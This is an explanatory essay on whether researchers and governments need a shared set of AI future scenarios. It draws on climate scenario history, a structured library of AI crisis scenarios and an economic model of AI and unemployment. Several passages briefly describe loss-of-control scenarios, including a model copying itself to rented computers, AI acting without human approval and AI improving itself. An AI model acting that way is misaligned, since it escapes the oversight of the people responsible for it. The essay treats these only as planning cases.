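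Without a common set, combining results later also takes extra work. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed 130 works and derived 12 concrete scenarios in which people lose control of AI. To estimate the economic damage from each, it used an existing estimate for a similar event or made a rough calculation. For one scenario, it assumed a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19. The next team to compare such scenarios will have to repeat much of this work unless it accepts the same 12.

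### Policies tested against the same futures

Separate scenario sets can hide how two uncertainties interact. Convergence Analysis shows this with two existing sets. Korinek once described three futures that differ in when AGI arrives: in about five years, in about 20, or "business as usual". Anthropic has three that differ in how hard it is to make AI safe, and combining the sets gives nine scenarios. Someone who looked only at timing might prefer to have 20 years to prepare, but if safety turned out to be easy, an early arrival could be better.

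Tests of laws are similarly hard to compare. Convergence Analysis also describes a study in which Hua and Belfield tested EU competition law against several uncertainties about AI. These had 486 possible combinations, so Hua and Belfield examined each uncertainty mostly on its own. If another team tested a new liability law against four futures of its own, both teams might report that their law holds up in most cases, but a minister with time for only one bill couldn't use those results to choose between them. If both teams had used the same futures, the minister could at least see in which ones each law fails.

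A common set would also make it harder for groups to choose convenient futures. A group that designs a policy and writes the scenarios for testing it may unintentionally describe worlds in which the policy works. The forum post *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* describes a similar problem in debates about AI risk, where one side imagines particular disasters, the other imagines particular successes, and each finds the other's stories easy to refute. With a common set, both sides would have to state what they expect in the same worlds. The set would not answer the post's larger question of how many of all possible futures turn out well, because scenario writers don't choose futures in proportion to how likely they are.

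### A shared vocabulary for governments

Governments can't coordinate their plans for an event if each has a different event in mind. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, conclude from climate change that a shared, science-based picture is an important first step toward collective action. They were writing about international reports on AI risk, which don't require common scenarios. Avin's *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* is more directly relevant. It surveys tools for exploring AI's future and argues that, although none can predict it reliably, they can create "common languages and models" for discussing which futures to seek and which to avoid.

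Several AI companies have published thresholds of dangerous capability at which they promise extra safety measures, but they have no common vocabulary for defining them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the thresholds differ so much that outsiders cannot compare them. Two governments that both worry about "loss of control" could also mean very different things by it. One might mean a model that copies itself to rented computers, and the other a slow transfer of decisions to systems that nobody understands. If they could refer to a numbered scenario, they would discover the difference early.

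If a shared set includes figures, researchers can also compare its scenarios with what actually happens. They can already do this with the SSP projections, which begin in 2015. *Monitoring Sustainable Global Development Along Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2023) proposes using such comparisons to judge how sustainably different regions are developing. Governments could make similar comparisons with AI scenarios to see which ones events are starting to resemble.

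### Futures that one group would not write

People tend to write the scenarios that their own work has taught them to expect. Mengesha and colleagues note that the US Federal Emergency Management Agency derived a national list of response capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism. A capability useful only against terrorism could therefore help in up to 80% of the scenarios, while one useful only in the other three could help in at most 20%. The British government kept an influenza pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and its preparations did not allow for a disease that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 does.

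AI researchers have blind spots of this kind too. Sarma and colleagues write that a long stagnation in AI would greatly change the strategic picture, but they don't develop that scenario because their subject is the arrival of AGI. Mengesha and colleagues' crisis scenarios mostly belong in a world of fast progress. The UK set has no future in which AI is extremely capable and stays under control. If these groups had to agree on one set, each would probably insist on a future that another had left out. That depends on who takes part, since a common set written by one group would have the same gaps as that group's own set.

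### Evidence from a study of AI crises

Mengesha and colleagues tried to fill the gaps more systematically. They chose four kinds of threat and, for each, three features that a crisis could have or lack.

| Threat | Features that vary between its scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether few or many have the capability; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has improved itself repeatedly |
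| Concentration of power | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority to use AI this way; whether AI acts without human approval |
| AI and biology | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether the actor has authority; whether few or many have the capability |
| AI and cyberattacks | Whether someone intends the outcome; whether few or many have the capability; whether AI acts without human approval |

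Three features with two values each give eight combinations per threat, or 32 in all. The team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination and chose the most severe when several fitted. The library has 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper contains both figures).

The team then listed 65 capabilities a government might need in a crisis, such as the ability to cut off an AI system's computing power, and rated 13 of them against the scenarios. For each pairing, the raters judged whether a government would need the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored how well the capability would work and how much harm it would do.

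Some loss-of-control scenarios made 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable. Biological scenarios made few indispensable, and one scenario about winning a race to AGI made none. The number of indispensable capabilities varied about as much within a threat as between threats. Mengesha and colleagues infer that the three features matter more for planning than the name of the threat, and that researchers should therefore collect scenarios in a structured way.

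If the finding holds, a common set with only one loss-of-control scenario would mislead a government about the capabilities it needs, because another loss-of-control crisis could require quite different ones.

The evidence is thin, though. Each capability had at most two ratings, all from the research team, who describe the results as illustrative. The team also picked scenarios to be as different as possible within each threat, so some of the variation comes from the method, and inconsistent ratings would add to it. Each combination of features has only one scenario, so the study can't show whether the features or other details of each story cause the differences. It also does not compare the library with an unstructured collection.

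A structured library is not necessarily a common one. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that a different team would have drawn different boundaries. Two teams could both follow the method carefully but choose different features and end up with results that nobody could combine.

The workload described in the study is a better argument for a common set. To rate 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios, experts must judge 1,820 pairings, preferably several times each, and the pilot covered about a fifth of them. Mengesha and colleagues say that the main limit is expert time rather than the supply of scenarios. A second team using the same library could rate some of the remaining 52 capabilities and add its results to the same table, but a team using its own library would have to start again.

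The study also contains a small example of what a common set can do. The team checked its crises against the UK government's five scenarios, which a separate group had written for another purpose. Every crisis could happen in at least two of the five, but only about 14% fitted "Slow Burn". The comparison shows that the library has few crises that fit a future in which AI progress slows. Any other team that makes the same check can compare its results with these.

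Everyone who uses a shared scenario library takes on its bias. Mengesha and colleagues weighted their scenarios equally, and they note that the mix of scenarios then acts as a weighting. If the American planners had given their 15 scenarios to all their allies, those allies would have prepared mainly for terrorism.

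## The case for keeping many sets

If every study of AI's future used the same few scenarios, a mistake in one scenario would affect all the studies, and there would be few results from other scenarios to check them against. Critics of common sets can point to climate research, where for more than a decade researchers used one very high emissions scenario, often as a picture of where the world was heading. In April 2026 the group that designs their scenarios wrote that emissions that high had become implausible.

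### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is the highest of the four original RCPs. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, traces it to 2007, when the IPCC wanted pathways that spanned the published scenarios. The modelling groups had no time to develop new ones, so they picked a few pathways that together covered 99% of published scenarios, with RCP8.5 at the top of the range. They left the matching descriptions of society for later. In the next round, modellers produced the same warming effect using SSP5, which describes a society that runs on fossil fuels, and the resulting SSP5-8.5 became the highest scenario.

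RCP8.5, a scenario at the top of the published range, makes a good stress test, but many people described it as "business as usual". The phrase can mean a world without climate policy, or the world to expect if nothing special happens. These came to be different worlds as governments adopted policies and renewable energy got cheaper. Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes a 2021 statement by Chris Field, a former co-chair of the IPCC's working group on impacts, and Marcia McNutt, head of the US National Academy of Sciences, that the "business-as-usual" description of RCP8.5 "remains 100% accurate". They meant a pathway with no climate policies, but by 2021 the world had such policies.

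Labeling a high-emissions scenario "business as usual" can distort results. A researcher might estimate the value of climate policy by subtracting the damage in a low-emissions scenario from the damage in the high one. If the world was never heading for the high scenario, the estimate is too large, and every study that uses the same baseline has the same error.

### The April 2026 paper

The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) organises rounds of climate model runs in which all groups use the same scenarios. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* describes seven scenarios for the new round, from very low to high. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in it that the high emission levels of the previous round (SSP5-8.5) "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They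 use "plausible" to mean having a non-negligible likelihood, and they call plausibility a subjective judgment. Many pathways at the low end of the old range also no longer match emission trends in the 2020s.

Pielke compared the new high scenario with the previous one, SSP5-8.5. In 2100 the new scenario emits 71 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry, against 128 billion in SSP5-8.5. When he ran both through the same simple climate model, the new one was 0.9°C cooler. IAMC, the consortium of modelling groups that supplies the emissions pathways, warns in *Scenarios for CMIP7* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100.

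### Pielke's reading

Pielke, a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, thinks the scenario misled the field. He writes that tens of thousands of research papers used implausible scenarios, that a similar number of headlines amplified the findings, and that governments wrote them into policy and regulation, all of it resting on "a foundation of sand".

In the comments under Schmidt's post, he blames the scenario's implausibility on an assumption that the world would return to coal, not on cheap renewables or climate policy. He says this assumption should never have been the only basis for the RCPs and SSPs. Another commenter replied that his sources did not show that every scenario depended on that assumption.

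Pielke also thinks the underlying fault remains, since nobody systematically checks whether scenarios are plausible before thousands of people use them. The new high scenario takes its social and economic assumptions from SSP3, whose population projections he calls ridiculous. He calculates that the scenario's warming effect in 2100 is 6.7 watts per square metre, above the 6 or so that he and two co-authors had earlier given as the upper end of the plausible range.

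### Schmidt's reading

Schmidt describes the new scenarios as a planned update and says people who present them as a retraction are acting in bad faith. Each round of modelling gets new scenarios because they have to start from what has happened. Scenarios in earlier rounds split from the historical record in 2000, 2005 and 2014, and those in this round split from it in 2023. Nobody in the early 1980s could have foreseen fracking, the Paris Agreement or the fall in the price of renewables.

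He also defends the high scenario on scientific grounds, because a climate model responds to emissions in the same way whatever kind of society produced them. The last IPCC assessment averaged model results at fixed levels of warming, and only SSP5-8.5 warmed enough models to 3°C and 4°C. In another project, ice sheet modellers found that none of their models melted Greenland as fast as measured, even under RCP8.5. If models react too weakly, exaggerated emissions may produce more realistic results.

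But Schmidt concedes that consultants and banks have used CMIP projections "as if they were real predictions", and that adaptation planners have often assumed a particular pathway was the most likely. He also thinks the decade it takes to update the pathways is far too long.

### Where the two disagree

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. In his reply to the post, Pielke said that extreme scenarios have plenty of legitimate scientific uses, and Schmidt accepts that people misread them. The two sides still disagree over whether the scenario was flawed from the start and whether the field should have reacted sooner.

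Criticism of the extreme scenarios was in print while the previous round of model runs was under way. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite criticism from 2017, and Schmidt dates that round to about 2016–2019. This weakens his claim that critics raised the problem many years after the last models had run.

Pielke overstates the damage. He counts papers that used RCP8.5 as a stress test together with papers that used it as the expected future, but only the second group made the mistake he describes. He also writes that the old scenarios "describe impossible futures", a much stronger claim than van Vuuren and colleagues make.

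### What the episode implies for an AI set

On Pielke's reading, an AI set would need an outside check on plausibility before release, and nobody should call one of its scenarios the baseline unless someone has defended it as the expected path. The British government's advisers already use that word for their five scenarios, meaning only a common starting point, but readers could easily take it to mean the expected path.

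On Schmidt's reading, the set should keep its extreme scenarios, and everyone should expect them to become outdated. The remedies would be to replace outdated scenarios quickly and give users better warnings.

His scientific defence applies only partly to AI. Ice melts at the same rate whatever kind of society caused the warming, but AI's effect on jobs depends on who adopts it and why, so an implausible scenario makes a study based on it less reliable. The nearest equivalent to a warming level would be a capability level. A team could report how well a safety measure works once AI can do a month's software work alone, and the finding would hold whether that happened in 2027 or 2035.

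In AI, the slow-progress scenarios have become outdated first. By METR's estimate, leading systems had already passed the 2030 software limit in the OECD's "Progress Stalls" by the month it was published. If "Progress Stalls" had been the field's only slow scenario, every study of slow progress would have started from an outdated limit. The UK set gave researchers an alternative.

### Anchoring on a few futures

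Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or story one encounters. Scenario planning is supposed to counter it, but *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) reports mixed evidence that it does. The paper also notes that a typical workshop considers few futures. Participants often choose the two drivers they find most uncertain, combine them into four themes and never look at the other possible futures.

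The evidence on whole research fields is indirect. *Key Benchmarks of Global Emissions Scenarios 2025* (Scheifinger, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) finds that most emissions scenarios still rest on a narrow set of narratives aligned with SSP1 and SSP2, even though the scenarios' numbers vary widely. Convenience is one likely reason, since teams can choose the SSPs without believing that they are the best futures to study. Van Vuuren and colleagues explain that the teams behind the new climate scenarios could have used other accounts of society, but chose SSPs because these came with detailed numbers and could be used in the time available.

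But people also narrow their thinking without a common set. Carlsen (2024), in *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development*, notes that the vast majority of sustainability scenarios fit one of six types, such as "business as usual", "economic optimism" or "regional competition". Researchers identified those types in 2012, several years before the SSPs were final.

Scenarios in a large collection can share errors too. In *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*, Riahi, Clarke and colleagues compared 1,595 emissions scenarios with recent statistics on energy and emissions. In 966 of them, coal use in 2025 differed from the reference figure by more than 25%, and only 347 passed every check. None of the 122 scenarios from ENGAGE, a European research project, passed, although eight families of models had produced them. All 21 scenarios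 from a network of central banks and financial supervisors passed. Teams that follow one project's instructions may well make the same errors, although the published counts do not show why each scenario failed.

### Surprises and hidden disagreement

Van Vuuren and colleagues asked for a top scenario "as high as plausible" and a bottom one "as low as plausible", and they acknowledge that the real future may fall outside this range. Any small set carries this risk, but if a field has only one set, nobody may be studying the futures outside it.

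A common set also hides some kinds of disagreement. If two economists get different growth rates from the same rapid scenario, readers can see that they disagree, but if one of them thinks the scenario itself makes no sense, her results will not show it, because she had to use it anyway. AI researchers disagree widely about which futures deserve study, including whether robots will keep pace with software and whether progress could stall. RAND's researchers had the benefit of making disagreement visible in mind when they preferred structured disagreement to consensus among forecasting models.

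An authoritative publisher makes the problem worse. Van Vuuren and colleagues refuse to give probabilities for their scenarios, partly because researchers disagree on the judgments this requires, and they leave the question of likelihood to others. Pielke still calls the scenarios "official", and Schmidt objects to people who describe them that way. Readers of climate scenarios are still arguing about this after decades of explanation, so a first set of AI scenarios from a government or a large institute would probably cause the same argument.

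### Many scenarios in one format

A middle position between a single set and complete independence is for each group to write its own scenarios but use shared definitions and units and put the results in an open scenario database.

The IAMC's *AR6 Scenario Explorer*, the climate research database for the IPCC's last assessment, holds 3,131 quantitative scenarios from 188 modelling frameworks. But it served only one report, and checking the submissions under a deadline was slow. Researchers then proposed a "live" database that would accept and check scenarios continuously, so much of the work would be done before the next assessment began.

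The Scenario Compass Initiative now runs such a database, drawing on six working groups of scientists and money from the Bezos Earth Fund. A team first uploads its scenario to a "sandbox", where it can see the results of automatic checks and choose whether the upload is only a test. Published scenarios then move to the public database, and the initiative releases a curated selection each year.

IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* is open to any modelling team, whether or not its work is relevant to the IPCC. To be assessed quantitatively, a scenario must come from a formal model and run to at least 2040.

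Scenario Compass Initiative's *Contribution to IPCC AR7* sets out the terms:

- Teams keep all rights to their data and may publish or share it elsewhere.
- Anyone may reuse public data in scientific analysis and must cite the original team, but the licence restricts redistribution.
- Teams may share unpublished scenarios with IPCC authors early and ask the initiative to keep them private until a journal accepts the paper.
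- Submission is voluntary and does not guarantee a place in the IPCC report.

The last database worked differently, because nobody could get the data from it until the IPCC report came out.

The IPCC has avoided depending on the new database. Its *Open letter on projected futures in the context of sustainable development*, from one chapter's writers, says that the next assessment will not rely on a single database. The letter asks teams to use a common data template if they can, and there is a separate survey for scenarios told in words. Another letter, which Abdalah Mokssit sent on the IPCC's behalf, lists five community databases as examples, including one for transport and one for climate impacts.

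Most AI scenarios are stories that run to about 2030 and did not come from a formal model, so they would fail Scenario Compass's conditions for quantitative assessment. An AI database would need a format suited to them. Even a short template would help. For example, the OECD and UK scenarios may count a different number of working hours as a month, and a template could require each group to state its number so that readers could compare them.

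The research behind an open database may not itself be open. *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios* explains that most scenarios in the IPCC's database come from projects that run the same experiments on several models, and that not every modelling team can join these projects. It proposes a platform open to all and names staff time, money and uneven quality as the likely obstacles.

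### Choosing varied scenarios from a large pool

A database that accepts whatever people submit is what scientists call an "ensemble of opportunity". The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Guided Exploration* warns that some assumptions appear often in such databases because they were conventional or researchers were studying them. If 200 AI scenarios had fast progress and 20 had slow progress, that would not show that fast progress was ten times as likely. Someone who needs five scenarios therefore has to choose them by some rule.

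One rule is to filter. Riahi and colleagues removed scenarios that conflicted with recent data or raised concerns about feasibility, near-term plausibility or sustainability, and kept 162. Verpoort, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Evaluation Criteria*, publish such criteria as free software so that different groups can apply them. Scientists disagree about where the limits should lie, so the platform lets users set their own. The Scenario Compass Initiative's *Methodology* explains that the platform also hides scenarios that fail the historical checks, without deleting them. This kind of filter suits energy scenarios because, for example, a nuclear power station that nobody has announced will not open within five years. It would be riskier for AI scenarios, where it could remove the sudden breaks from trend that critics of a common set most want to keep.

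Another rule is to weight the scenarios so that common types do not dominate the pool's averages. *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* (Beath, Smith and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for this.

A third approach measures how different the scenarios are. Carlsen reports Scenario Diversity Analysis results for the five SSPs. A larger number means that two scenarios are further apart.

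| Distance | Pairs of scenarios |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | SSP1 and SSP3 |
| 5.5 | SSP3 and SSP5 |
| 4.8 | SSP4 and SSP5 |
| 4.6 | SSP2 and SSP5 |
| 3.9 | SSP1 and SSP4; SSP1 and SSP5; SSP2 and SSP3 |
| 3.7 | SSP1 and SSP2; SSP3 and SSP4 |
| 2.2 | SSP2 and SSP4 |

For a team with time for only three scenarios, SSP1, SSP3 and SSP5 are the most varied choice in the table, with an average distance of 5.0. SSP1, SSP2 and SSP4 average only 3.3, mostly because SSP2 and SSP4 are so close. The most varied choice leaves out SSP2, the middle-of-the-road future, so a team that also wants something close to current trends would need to add it. The distances also depend on which features the analysts compare.

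Carlsen then asked the 2022-era GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT to compare the texts of the SSPs. It also put SSP2 close to SSP4, but it described SSP1 and SSP5 as both focusing on sustainable development, even though SSP5 describes a fossil-fuelled world.

Software can also generate the pool. Abdelwahed and colleagues describe the starting situation and list the possible events and what each one requires and changes. Their program, Polyscene, then finds every distinct outcome that a limited number of events can produce. It treats likely and unlikely outcomes alike, so familiar futures have no advantage.

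They tested it on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, and each pair could be at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 combinations. With at most five events, the program produced eight scenarios in which five different pairs went to war. Three of those wars had broken out by January 2026, and the scenarios missed no war among the six countries. The scenarios from a second test, on shipping, included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024.

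The war result is impressive, but the team chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, so hindsight may have improved the result. An AI version would be harder because people would first have to agree on a list of possible events and what makes each one possible, and much of the disagreement about AI is over that list.

### A common set need not be the only one

Supporters of a common set can answer most of these objections by pointing out that researchers could use it alongside their own scenarios. Climate research already works this way, with the main climate models running a handful of shared scenarios while databases hold thousands of others. The two groups are connected. *CMIP7-ScenarioMIP emissions set and probabilistic climate outcomes* (Kikstra, Högner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the seven new shared scenarios came from about 90 candidates. Van Vuuren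 and colleagues call their storylines illustrative and expect other researchers to combine the climate results with many different accounts of society.

The climate set is small mainly because full climate models take so much computing time to run. Most economic models of AI take far less, so a team could run two or three common scenarios for comparison and then a dozen of its own. The common runs would show how its model differs from others, and its own runs could explore a stall, a sudden jump or anything else the common set leaves out.

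This works less well when people supply the answers. Karger and colleagues gave every respondent three scenarios, and each extra one would have made the survey longer. Mengesha and colleagues found that expert time was their main limit. If a team has room for only three scenarios and adopts three common ones, it has no room for its own ideas. A common set would most likely narrow what people study in cases like these.

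## What the set would contain and whether it would carry numbers

Nobody has published a specification for a shared set of AI scenarios, but teams that write scenarios for their own studies have already faced most of the choices: how many scenarios to write, how they differ, whether governments act in them and whether to attach probabilities. The hardest choice is how much of each scenario to put into numbers.

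### How many scenarios

Most teams settle on three to five scenarios. Korinek and colleagues have three, which roughly match three groups of published estimates. The effect in their modest scenario is slightly larger than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate. The substantial one matches what banks and consultancies forecast in 2023, and the extreme one belongs with work on how AGI might speed up growth. Most experts would therefore recognise their own view in one of the three. But according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a web page that accompanies the paper, some of the economists who reviewed an early draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

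Arranging three scenarios on a single scale can hide other possible combinations. Korinek and colleagues vary how fast AI advances and spreads and how badly it disrupts work, and they raise both together from one scenario to the next. In a footnote, they combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and assume that the economy is slow to add capital. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but compensating the workers who lose out would take 84% of that gain, compared with just over a third in the extreme scenario. Somebody who saw only the three main scenarios might conclude that growth can easily cover workers' losses.

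The OECD's design, with four main scenarios and two variants of each, suits this problem. A common set could have a short core for surveys, which have room for only a few scenarios, and named variants for models, which can run them with little extra effort.

The core also needs a scenario low enough for people who expect little AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers worked on the Karger study, regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Panel members compare the world of 2030 with scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario describes AI close to AGI, so people who expect much less have no suitable option.

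The post's complaint that the slow scenario assumes too much progress is weaker now for software. Wladawsky-Berger quotes the 2026 study as defining slow progress to mean that AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. METR's estimate that AI could handle 12-hour tasks suggests that it was near that level in February 2026, although METR's tasks are not freelance jobs. The slow scenario also has robots that unload dishwashers in some homes, which is still a demanding assumption. The post's general point still applies to any set that lacks a scenario in which progress stalls.

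### Causes or outcomes

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* uses two causes as its variables, automated research and the concentration of control. FRI's scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030 but not how it got there. The UK scores include an outcome, the displacement of workers.

Defining scenarios by their causes suits people who want to steer events. For example, someone who studies limits on computing power needs to know whether progress came from larger training runs or from better methods. Describing capability is enough for most studies of consequences, and it lets researchers who disagree about the causes use the same scenario. Outcomes are the worst basis for a common set. Partnership on AI's "Fast" scenario illustrates the problem because it has job losses built in.

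A description of capability is not enough for the extreme scenario. Anthropic writes that this future would probably require AI that improves itself. An economist can ignore the source of the improvement, because capability is an input to the economic model, but it matters to somebody studying loss of control.

Scenarios could specify adoption or leave it for respondents to estimate. Korinek told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI that nobody uses will have no economic impact, and his team fixes adoption in each scenario. Karger and colleagues left it to their respondents. A common set could serve both approaches if it listed adoption separately from capability, so that a study could keep one and replace the other.

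### Government action

UK officials left out new policy by their own government, and Anthropic's online version of the model leaves out policy responses altogether. As with the SSPs, a researcher can then add a policy and measure the difference it makes. Korinek and colleagues do a simple version of this for the extreme scenario, calculating that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore the income of the workers who lose out.

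CFG instead writes laws and new institutions into its stories, which makes them more believable, since few people expect a government to do nothing as unemployment reaches 12%. For that reason, the extreme scenario shouldn't be read as a forecast. It should still leave out the government's response, because researchers want to compare different responses. Other countries' policies are harder to leave out, and a scenario about a race between states needs some. The simplest rule is to assume that the laws in force on the release date stay unchanged and to list every exception.

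### Probabilities

Korinek and colleagues, like the designers of the climate scenarios, attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and they write that nobody can yet rule out any of the three. The argument for including probabilities is that users will weight the scenarios anyway. Without guidance, a finance ministry choosing a budget may treat them as equally likely or assume that the middle one is the forecast.

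FRI writes the scenarios first and then asks people how likely each one is. In the Karger study, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, AI experts 38%, skilled forecasters 45% and the public 41%. Separating the two steps works, but the question has to be worded carefully. No scenario will come true in every detail, so forecasters can only say which one will be closest to what happens.

LEAP's question is even further from asking for a plain probability. It asks what percentage of panel members will choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match. Wladawsky-Berger reports that the average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. A forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would vote for rapid and most of the rest for moderate would answer 23% for rapid, even though she thought rapid had no chance of winning the vote. FRI first reported the figures as ordinary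 probabilities. It agreed to correct this after a reader objected, according to a comment under the post *Introducing LEAP*.

A single average also hides how unsure forecasters are. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that only about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. It would be best to leave probabilities out of the shared scenarios and let forecasters publish them separately, with a date and the exact question.

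### From AI capability to unemployment

Korinek and colleagues, who work with the research institute of a company that sells AI, have the most detailed set of numbers. Their model treats the US economy as a collection of tasks, in which AI can affect only the cognitive ones. They assign these to management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. A scenario consists mainly of five assumptions about AI, with these values for the start of 2030.

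| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI takes over | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The first step is to work out how much more productive the economy becomes. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks and people use it 40% of the time, so AI is involved in 12% of all work. The gain on that work is 0.45 in logarithms, which is the same as 57%. Labour earns 60% of national income, so the effect on the whole economy is approximately

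0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

or about 3%. GDP rises by more than this, 8.3%, because firms also invest more. The stock of machines, buildings and computers ends up 13.8% larger than it would have been without AI.

The second step divides the gain between workers and owners of capital. When AI takes over a task, the wages for that task become income for the computers' owners. Firms want more computers, and if the supply can't keep up, their price rises and owners receive more of the gain. The model assumes that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%.

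The third step is a rise in unemployment. Firms need fewer people in cognitive jobs and more people elsewhere, because the richer economy buys more of everything. There would be few layoffs if wages in cognitive jobs fell at once to the level at which firms would employ everybody. In the model, wages close only half of that gap each year, so firms dismiss people in the meantime. The dismissed workers look for both kinds of job, but they find work outside their old field much more slowly.

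The model also accounts for faster research, since a richer economy spends more on it. This adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would have been.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
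| Workers' share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Workers as a group earn almost exactly as much in the extreme scenario as they would without AI. All of the extra GDP goes to owners of capital, while electricians and nurses gain about as much as programmers and managers lose.

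### Which results rest on assumptions

The model's figures for normal times, such as how often people quit and how long they look for work, come from labour force surveys. The starting values for AI in mid-2026 are partly measured. The share of tasks that AI affects, 14%, comes from how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI system. For the frequency of use, Korinek and colleagues start from the 18% of firms that reported using AI in late 2025 and lower it to 10%, because those firms use AI for only some of their work. The team chose every value for 2030 in the table of assumptions.

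The assumption about capital also has a large effect. If a 1% rise in the price of capital increased its supply by only 1%, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI, instead of 9.7% higher. If firms could get any amount of capital at today's price, the average wage would be 30.1% higher. GDP would be up by 21.3% in the first case and by 43.3% in the second.

Unemployment depends most on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues say economists don't agree on that speed, and they reran the extreme scenario with several values for it.

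| Wage gap that closes each year | Wages in cognitive jobs | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | 2.6% |
| Half (the main version) | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | 21.7% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | 24.0% |

The AI is the same in all four rows. Cognitive workers suffer in each, but whether they lose pay or jobs depends on a number that nobody has determined precisely. The broad results, that GDP rises and income moves from labour to capital, are the most secure, and the 17.9% figure is much less so.

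The model also leaves out robots, recessions, financial crises and any fall in spending by people who have lost their jobs. Its assumptions about research are cautious, since discoveries do not lead to better AI. More than one reviewer thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### The survey of US adults

Korinek and colleagues also asked what the public expects. In August 2026, the polling firm Morning Consult asked 10,980 adults which of eight tasks AI would be able to do, how often people would use it, whether it would replace workers, how much time it saves, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a new job. The team converted each person's answers into assumptions for the model and ran it. The median result was GDP 8.6% above its path without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. For the middle half of respondents,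 the GDP gain ranged from 3% to 19%.

The respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment themselves, so those figures depend heavily on how the team converted their answers. The median respondent expected AI to do six of the eight tasks by 2030, on a list that runs from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The team treats this as about 71% of cognitive work, or 44% of all work. But when it asked people in cognitive jobs about their own work, the median answer was that AI could do tasks that take up 27% of their hours. That converts to about 17% of all work, less than the modest scenario assumes.

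Another problem with the question about time saved is that it asks about a task that suits today's AI, but the model uses the answer as the gain in 2030. The team also took values it had not asked about, such as how fast wages adjust, from the substantial scenario. The result is based on the 3,259 people who were asked about 2030 and answered all five questions. The survey is reasonable evidence that many Americans expect very capable AI that people use for less than half of what it can do, but weak evidence that they expect the substantial scenario's economy.

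### GATE and the FRI panel

Epoch AI's *GATE* calculates how capable AI becomes, whereas Korinek and colleagues choose this in advance. In GATE, investors pay for computing power, which makes AI more capable. More capable AI automates more tasks, which raises output and attracts further investment. Epoch AI calls this the automation feedback loop. Economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised how it links AI and investment.

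The feedback produces very fast growth in GATE. The model's default settings gave world growth of 23% in 2027, a figure the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* met with some disbelief. Epoch AI later added obstacles to the model, including investors' uncertainty and the difficulty of moving workers between jobs. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, the modified model still gives growth of 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges there that no single model can capture every bottleneck.

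The two models therefore require different inputs from a common scenario. The Korinek model takes a path of AI capability as input. GATE produces that path as a result, so a user would have to adjust the settings until GATE reproduced the scenario's path, and two users could do that with different settings.

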